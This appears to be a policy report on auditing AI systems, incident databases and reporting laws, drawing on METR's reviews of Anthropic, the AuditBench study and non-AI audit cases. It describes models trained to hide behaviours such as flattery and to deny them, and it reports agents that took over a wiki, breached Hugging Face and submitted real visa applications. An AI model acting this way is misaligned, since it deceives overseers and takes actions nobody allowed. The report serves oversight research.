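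Outsiders can also make a company look harder at its own records. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth cybersecurity incident, which happened in January 2026. Anthropic reports that staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR.

Reviewers have caught mistakes with less access than this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic supported this with a survey of how people used its model, but counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of newer evidence, but said publicly that the report didn't adequately support it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

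### What METR could publish

The terms have changed from one review to the next. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, and said that it had redacted nothing. They had agreed to the work before the new access began and had seen only the internal version of the report.

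Anthropic gave up the veto under the arrangement announced in October. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Sizov reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

By METR's own account, the terms for its November review were less restrictive for Anthropic. METR says the company could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had started work in August, two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

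Anthropic used its right to redact extensively. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the assessment of research speed. Redaction was less of a problem in METR's pilot study of four AI companies earlier in the year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions, apart from cases marked in the text.

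How much a redaction matters depends partly on whether evaluators have an agreed standard to apply. A reader can trust a financial auditor's signature without seeing every receipt, because the rules of accounting are public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI risk has no such rules yet. Companies don't make standardised claims that an evaluator could confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to use judgement, which other researchers can't test without the evidence.

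### The dispute over independence

Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. Gyges wrote this before Anthropic had announced the arrangement's details.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

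METR replies in general terms on its website that donations fund its work, and that its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they still can't know what a more independent evaluator would have found. METR has twice contradicted Anthropic in public, over the inadequate evidence in May and the warning threshold in November, which is some evidence in its favour. But METR chose to publish those disagreements, and readers can't tell how many others, if any, it let pass.

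More money could partly answer the objection about staff. Gyges put METR's total staff at about 35, few of whom test models, compared with thousands of people at Anthropic. A month before Gyges wrote, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which could pay for many more evaluators. Even with more staff, METR couldn't read every transcript, so its value will depend on how well it chooses what to check.

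Authority is harder to obtain. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't send its examiners home, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The law also backs an examiner's order to fix something. METR can find an error and usually publish it, which may shorten the detection delay, but Anthropic decides whether and when to repair it.

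OpenAI has adopted a narrower version, signing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

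Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full text of METR's November assessment, which had been redacted. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying the redacted material could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He argued that a reason not to publish the material was no reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

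## The case for audits, and who should pay the auditor

A job applicant can see that a hiring program has rejected her, but not that it rejects women more often than men. That pattern appears only when someone compares the results of hundreds of applicants, and applicants don't have those records. Supporters of audits argue that finding errors no user can see requires trained examiners with access to the system and its data.

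An audit corrects an error only if the auditor finds it and reports it honestly, even when the client would prefer otherwise, and the company then fixes it. Researchers have tested how well audits work, though the best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from audits of factories.

### Looking for hidden behaviours in AI models

*AuditBench* directly tests whether an examiner can find a fault that a model conceals. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flatter the user, and others invent citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. Others give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally, so the public could use them for years without noticing anything. Each behaviour has four versions, because the researchers used two methods to teach it and two to train the models not to admit it.

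The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that the model had a hidden behaviour, and it could question the model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), very roughly 19,000 words. It then had to name ten candidate behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

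| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model supplying varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
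| Altering the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because the agent used its tools badly. When the agent could make the model continue raw text but had no helper, it never did so in two thirds of the runs. Some tools did harm. Models that the researchers had altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own.

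These results complicate the argument that auditors need access. Tools for reading or altering a model's internal state raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confessing. Asking better questions helped more than these tools did. Still, the three best tools require control over the exact text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat user doesn't have.

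The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (taught from documents, with the weaker training against confessing) and 22.2% on the hardest (taught from example conversations, with the stronger training). The best tool overall reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. A developer who tested its auditors only on the easy models would greatly overestimate them.

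These figures measure coverage per unit of effort. They don't show how many days a fault would last, which depends mostly on when someone decides to run an audit. More effort helps with some faults much more than others. With ordinary chat, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one group of models it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If that rate is accurate, the agent would need about 47 runs for a 95% chance of finding the bias. With the best tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so two runs would almost certainly be enough.

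The test was easier than a real audit. An agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, but a developer who received ten suspicions from a real auditor would have to investigate all of them. A real auditor also doesn't know in advance that there is something to find. The models may also be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training of this kind can leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually.

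### How many planted errors expert reviewers find

Human experts also miss many errors. Scientific journals ask specialists to look for errors in papers before publication, and Schroter, Godlee and colleagues tested how well reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* did this. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they altered three published reports of clinical trials and asked 607 reviewers to assess them. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the alterations included nine major errors and five minor ones, and that 418 to 522 people reviewed each paper. The average reviewer found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper.

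At the lower figure, one reviewer catches 29% of the major errors. If reviewers missed errors independently and all the errors were equally easy to find, two reviewers would together catch about half and three would catch 64%. It would take nine to catch 95%. Real reviewers probably notice many of the same errors, so even nine might not be enough.

Untrained reviewers in a *BMJ* trial took their time, spending an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. They found 2.6 major errors per review, or about one for every 40 minutes of expert time.

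Training helped only a little. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that *BMJ* reviewers who took a self-taught course found more errors, but the gain didn't appear to last. Reviewers who attended a workshop showed no significant improvement. *Impact of interventions* pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring and found no effect on review quality, though results varied widely between trials.

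These findings apply only loosely to AI audits, because a reviewer reads a finished manuscript, while an auditor with proper access can ask for the underlying data and run new tests. But the *BMJ* result is a reason not to treat one expert's approval as evidence that a system has no serious faults.

### Face-analysis companies tested twice

The repair delay starts when an error is found, and an auditor usually has no power to end it. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined what companies did after an audit called Gender Shades publicly named them. Gender Shades had tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found that they made more errors on women and on people with darker skin.

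All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. They also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%, so a customer who looked at the overall figure could easily have missed the problem.

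Amazon and Kairos could have read the first audit and checked their own products for the same fault. Their high error rates suggest that companies respond more to being named in a bad report than to learning that a fault is common in their industry. But the comparison is small, and companies were not assigned to the two groups at random. The auditors also had no earlier test of Amazon and Kairos, so we can't tell whether those two had improved. The three named companies knew which photographs the auditors used, so some of their gains may not have extended to other faces.

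Seven months is long compared with the few days OpenAI took to withdraw its flattering model. But OpenAI could restore a previous version, while the face-analysis companies had to build better models.

### New York City's hiring audits

Public embarrassment works only if audit results are published. New York City tried to guarantee this with *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Since July 2023, employers who use such software have had to commission a bias audit every year and post a summary on their websites. The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor.

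The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Under the city's law, employers must publish the ratio, but they don't have to meet a minimum or fix anything.

Few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants are supposed to receive. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software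 to manage job applications, according to an industry report.

No one can tell how many of the others broke the law, because a missing audit may mean that an employer is ignoring the law or that the law doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The law applies only if the software's output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their software meets this test. Two companies can use the same program in ways that require only one of them to get an audit.

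Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The largest fine is $1,500 a day per violation, while a published audit showing bias could be evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the researchers' suspicion that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding the others. Nearly all of the published ratios were above 0.8.

Some of those ratios may be too favourable because applicants often don't state their race or sex. Suppose a program advances 200 of 400 men and 172 of 400 women, for a ratio of 0.86, and also advances 50 of 200 people whose sex the employer doesn't know. If all 200 were women, the women's rate would drop to 37% and the ratio to 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often push a published result below 0.8. They also saw employers replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address,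 which makes it hard to check whether a tool has improved.

The city's enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, New York's chief financial watchdog. The city department responsible for the law had found one problem in 32 published audits, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

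The auditors also placed test calls to the city's helpline, which worked much like planted errors. Three quarters of the calls about hiring software never reached the department, which relied on complaints to find violations. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints as of its publication, but that is less reassuring if real callers were having the same trouble.

According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. By then the law had been in force for 29 months. The comptroller, whom the department had not hired, eventually uncovered the failure by auditing the department itself.

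### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had the more basic problem that its auditors were making numbers up. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing the work properly would have cost around 40,000 for the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

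The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
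- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison. The first two rows of the table cover soot and dust from boiler chimneys. In those rows, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

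| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants where it had been assigned and spot-checked, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

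Plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at plants under the old one, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

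Only the worst polluters cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Accurate reports changed behaviour where plants expected a serious penalty. The regulator seldom took its toughest measures, such as cutting off electricity, against plants slightly over a limit, but used them in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but other things could also have changed by then. Duflo and colleagues also think the parts depend on each other. Without spot checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.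 They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The auditor's report must state whether the developer complied and make recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026).

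The law includes rules meant to keep auditors honest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists detailed requirements for auditors' competence, screening for conflicts of interest, and publication of the report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the law's requirement that auditors also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditors still have few settled standards to follow.

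The developer still picks the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Gujarat had safeguards too. It required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, nearly three in ten readings falsely showed compliance. Screening can exclude auditors who own shares in the developer, but it doesn't stop those who pass from wanting to be rehired the next year.

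That pressure could be stronger in AI because few companies are large enough to need these audits. An auditor with three clients would lose a third of its income by offending one of them. But a published report on a famous company will attract more readers than a pollution report filed with a state office, and an auditor caught hiding something might never work again. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help when an industry has only a few auditors, but add that recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight. METR avoids part of the conflict by refusing cash from the companies it reviews, though those companies still decide whether to give it access.

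A version of the Gujarat reform for AI might have a regulator assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. Spot checks would be harder than in Gujarat. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading in a day, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. The regulator could give auditors some models with planted faults, like those in *AuditBench*, without telling them which ones. It could then easily identify an auditor who found few of the faults, or who found them and didn't report them.

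Developers could reasonably object that a randomly assigned auditor might know little about their systems and would see their secrets. Changing auditors every year would also waste the months each one spent learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex industries for this reason.

Illinois's penalties are modest too. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Gujarat's regulator could shut factories down, but its audits changed the behavior of only the worst offenders.

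### Whether annual audits are too slow

The main objection to audits is that they are slow by design. If an error starts the day after an annual audit, the next audit is a year away. If it starts at a random time, the next audit is six months away on average. Reporting adds to the delay. Gujarat's auditors had until 15 February of the following year to file, so a reading taken in April could take ten months to reach the regulator.

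The delay grows quickly if auditors miss errors. Suppose each annual audit has a 35.5% chance of catching a given error, which was the success rate of *AuditBench*'s agent with ordinary chat. The average time to detection then rises from six months to about 28, because some errors survive several audits. At 58%, the rate for the best tool, it would be about 15 months, and many AI models will have been replaced by then.

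Four audits a year, each with a 35.5% chance of catching the error, would cut the average time to catch it to seven months. Putting the same effort into one annual audit would give it an 83% chance and an average of eight and a half months, so most of the improvement comes from the extra effort rather than the more frequent schedule. Both averages assume that an audit's chance of success doesn't depend on whether earlier audits failed. If auditors keep missing an error for the same reason, neither approach will find it.

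A fixed schedule also gives a company time to prepare. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters or burn less fuel that day. An AI developer could bring its paperwork up to date just before the annual visit and let it lapse afterwards. Unannounced checks between audits would make it more likely to be caught.

One defense of audits is that a slow mechanism is better than one that would never find the error. For errors that no user can see, an average of 28 months may be the fastest correction available, unless someone inside the company happens to look.

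The other reply is that audits prevent errors, and a measure of correction time can't record this because an error that never happened has no start date. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants cut their pollution once they expected the regulator to receive honest reports. The evidence from New York is harder to interpret. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using hiring software even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. If the software was biased, the law protected applicants without anyone finding the bias. But some of those employers may have given up a fair tool and gone back to human recruiters, whose decisions the law doesn't require anyone to audit.

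## The case for keeping records: incident databases and duties to report

An AI program that took notes at an Australian patient's first urology appointment falsely wrote that she was using illegal drugs, according to a news story that the AI Incident Database listed in September 2026. The clinic can correct her file, but that won't warn other clinics that use the same program. Supporters of incident records want to warn everyone who might repeat the error. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls founding the database because companies kept repeating mistakes and had no shared record of them.

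Sharing reports of flaws could greatly reduce the time companies take to detect them. Suppose ten companies run the same flawed program, and each would take 60 days on average to notice the flaw by itself. If each company's chance of noticing is the same every day, the first will notice after six days on average. If it immediately tells the other nine and they recognise the flaw from its description, the average detection delay falls from 60 days to six.

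### From news story to database entry

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other public account of an AI failure. To decide whether to include it, editors check whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system was involved, whether the system helped cause the event, whether anyone was harmed or nearly harmed, and whether the evidence is adequate (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). They normally leave out false AI answers that nobody relied on and laboratory demonstrations of weaknesses. If later articles cover the same event, editors add them to the existing entry. The editors record what sources allege and don't rule on whether it is true.

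The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated nearly all of this for its monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the label given to most of its articles. About ten of the roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day remain after this filtering, although the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30. The OECD doesn't verify the articles.

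The monitor runs daily on events that are one to four days old. It is quick, but it stops adding articles to an event after four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Explanations of the cause and news of repairs often take more than four days to come out.

The AI Incident Database can add such follow-ups years later, but it can also be late to list an incident. It charts the lag between each incident and the first published report, and its own delay in listing that report adds to the lag. The story about the Australian patient has 14 August in its web address but is dated 18 September in the database, five weeks later. Another entry concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used a network of licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. A local station covered his arrest in October 2022, but the database didn't list the story until September 2026. Three days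 later it listed a former California officer who had reportedly used the same company's readers to track a woman he was seeing. Anyone who relied on the database would have learned of the Kansas case only after the California one had happened.

### Failures that reporters don't cover

Both collections depend on the press, so they contain few failures from places and industries that reporters rarely cover. The AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* puts African countries' share of incidents between February 2020 and July 2026 at about 1.3% in the OECD monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database. Lower use of AI may explain some of this, but the article attributes the gap to the databases' sources. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, by Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, finds a similar gap in finance. The International Monetary Fund linked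 the fall in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024 to algorithmic trading, but the existing database had no entry for it.

Failures inside private organisations are harder still to find, because outsiders have to learn of them before anyone can write about them. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to use incident counts to compare the safety of products without accounting for these gaps and for how widely people use each product.

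Press coverage also makes trends over time harder to interpret. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026) reports that the OECD monitor's incident count has been rising, but that incidents have stayed a stable share of all AI-related news events. The rise could therefore come from wider use of AI, more news coverage of it, or both.

### Whether an entry leads to a fix

There is very little public evidence that an entry in an incident database has led anyone to fix an AI system. The AI Incident Database records responses such as recalls, refunds and corrected court filings, but most of these would presumably have followed the event without the entry. McGregor writes that the project has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build safer systems, but his examples are of influence on journalism and international standards, and he doesn't describe a repair that followed from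 an entry.

As with audits, prevented failures are hard to observe, so such evidence would be hard to collect even if the databases worked well. There are also reasons to doubt that the entries help engineers much. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that reports of self-driving car crashes often lack the technical details that would distinguish one failure from another. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, conclude that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure, and that industry and government have not committed to them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a review of 202 incidents, finds that developers and users report too little.

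The people who know the cause of a failure usually work for the company involved. McGregor concedes that after eight years, companies and governments haven't contributed their own records as he had hoped.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must report regularly to investors, so their filings might fill some of the gap. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested this in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They took the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of the 307. The researchers then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

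| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the general language was only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases it covered both the kind of technology and the kind of harm, and in the rest it covered one or the other. The seven more substantial disclosures tended to follow a large loss or formal legal action. For example, Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its robotaxi business, Cruise. Of the 42 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla rated severe, two had a substantial disclosure.

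To check their search, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without a substantial disclosure, and found nothing they had missed. The low count doesn't show that companies broke the law, because securities rules require disclosure of what a reasonable investor would consider important. A wrongful arrest or an offensive answer may cost a company like Alphabet almost nothing. The study left out press releases and company blogs, where some incidents may have appeared.

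*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also used a more lenient test, based on whether the company had ever disclosed the general type of risk involved, before or after the incident. In 42% of cases, it had not. Even when a company had, an engineer at another company would learn little from a general warning, because it doesn't identify what failed.

### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

When a company keeps a safety warning to itself, others can repeat the same mistake, as happened in American aviation in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned only its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

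The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report such near misses confidentially. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA's analysts remove names from the reports and send hazard alerts to the FAA, airports, manufacturers and others who can act on them, but NASA can't order a repair.

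It is unclear how much the system has reduced accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, and McGregor gives much of the credit to the industry's habit of studying its failures. But over the same period airliners also gained better engines, collision alarms and terrain warnings, and there was no comparable group of pilots without a reporting system. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't show how often a hazard occurs.

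Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. A bird strike is much easier to recognise than most AI failures, so an AI incident reporting system probably couldn't reach 91%. The benefit of having several kinds of reporter should carry over better, since the signs of an AI failure are also often scattered among different people.

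The immunity would be harder to copy. A pilot fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away. An AI company worries more about lawsuits from people it has harmed, and a regulator can't waive those by itself.

### What starts the legal clock

Some lawmakers require incident reports instead of relying on voluntary ones. The main rules for AI developers differ in how long they allow for reporting and in how clearly they state when that period starts.

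| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer learns that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for some other cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
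| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | The article names no starting event | "Without undue delay" |

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten the time a company takes to discover an error. It took 81 days for Philadelphia police to learn that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip, and 72 of those days passed before the company itself discovered it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the police complained about the delay. Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit like California's with six days to spare, and a 72-hour limit would have cut the total from 81 days to 75. Because both limits start at discovery, a company that monitors its models poorly can still comply with either.

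A reporting deadline could help other companies detect a flaw sooner, provided someone passes the report on to them. In the example of ten companies with the same flaw, the average detection delay would be about nine days if the others heard 72 hours after the first company noticed, and 18 days if they heard after 15 days. If they heard after five weeks, as readers of the AI Incident Database did with the story about the Australian patient, the average delay would be 30 days.

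The laws do little to make reports available to others. California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish anonymised annual summaries. The EU doesn't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement.

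The dates may also stay secret. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes how OpenAI reported to the European Commission that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. The activity began in the spring, and the Commission confirmed the report in September without saying when it had arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long OpenAI took to report the incident. A rule that made companies publish the dates on which an incident began, was discovered and ended would at least let people compare detection delays.

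### Near misses and what happens after a report

Reporting duties can also fail when the threshold for reporting is too high. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and state officials told reporters that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

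GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near misses can reveal a fault much earlier because there are more of them. Suppose a safeguard fails 25 times a year, and one failure in 50 causes harm. On average, the first harm will come after two years, but the first near miss will come after about two weeks. As with alerts from monitors, it is difficult to find enough people to read all the reports.

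The federal guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 sets a lower threshold, though compliance is voluntary. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Hoefer thinks the definition would cover an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website, none of which the government processed. According to Hoefer, the guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and provides channels for reporting both to the three agencies.

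GovAI also recommends what should happen after a report, since reporting alone doesn't repair anything. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, using data that developers had to preserve. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already proposed an independent investigation agency, citing the boards that look for the root causes of transport accidents. The federal guidance asks companies to do some of this work themselves, including keeping tamper-resistant logs and analyzing the cause.

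### Candid reports and lawsuits

The main argument against incident databases and reporting duties is that an honest report can be used against the company that wrote it. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have a strong reason not to write them down. A useful report explains what went wrong, when staff found out and which safeguards didn't work, which are also the facts that someone suing the company would want to prove. McGregor notes that US courts can order companies to hand over such records, and that the danger has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting.

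The usual reply is a safe harbour. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends trying out such protection for candid, early reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models offers much less protection. It says that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing" (quoted by Hennis), which may make a company more willing to file but doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report.

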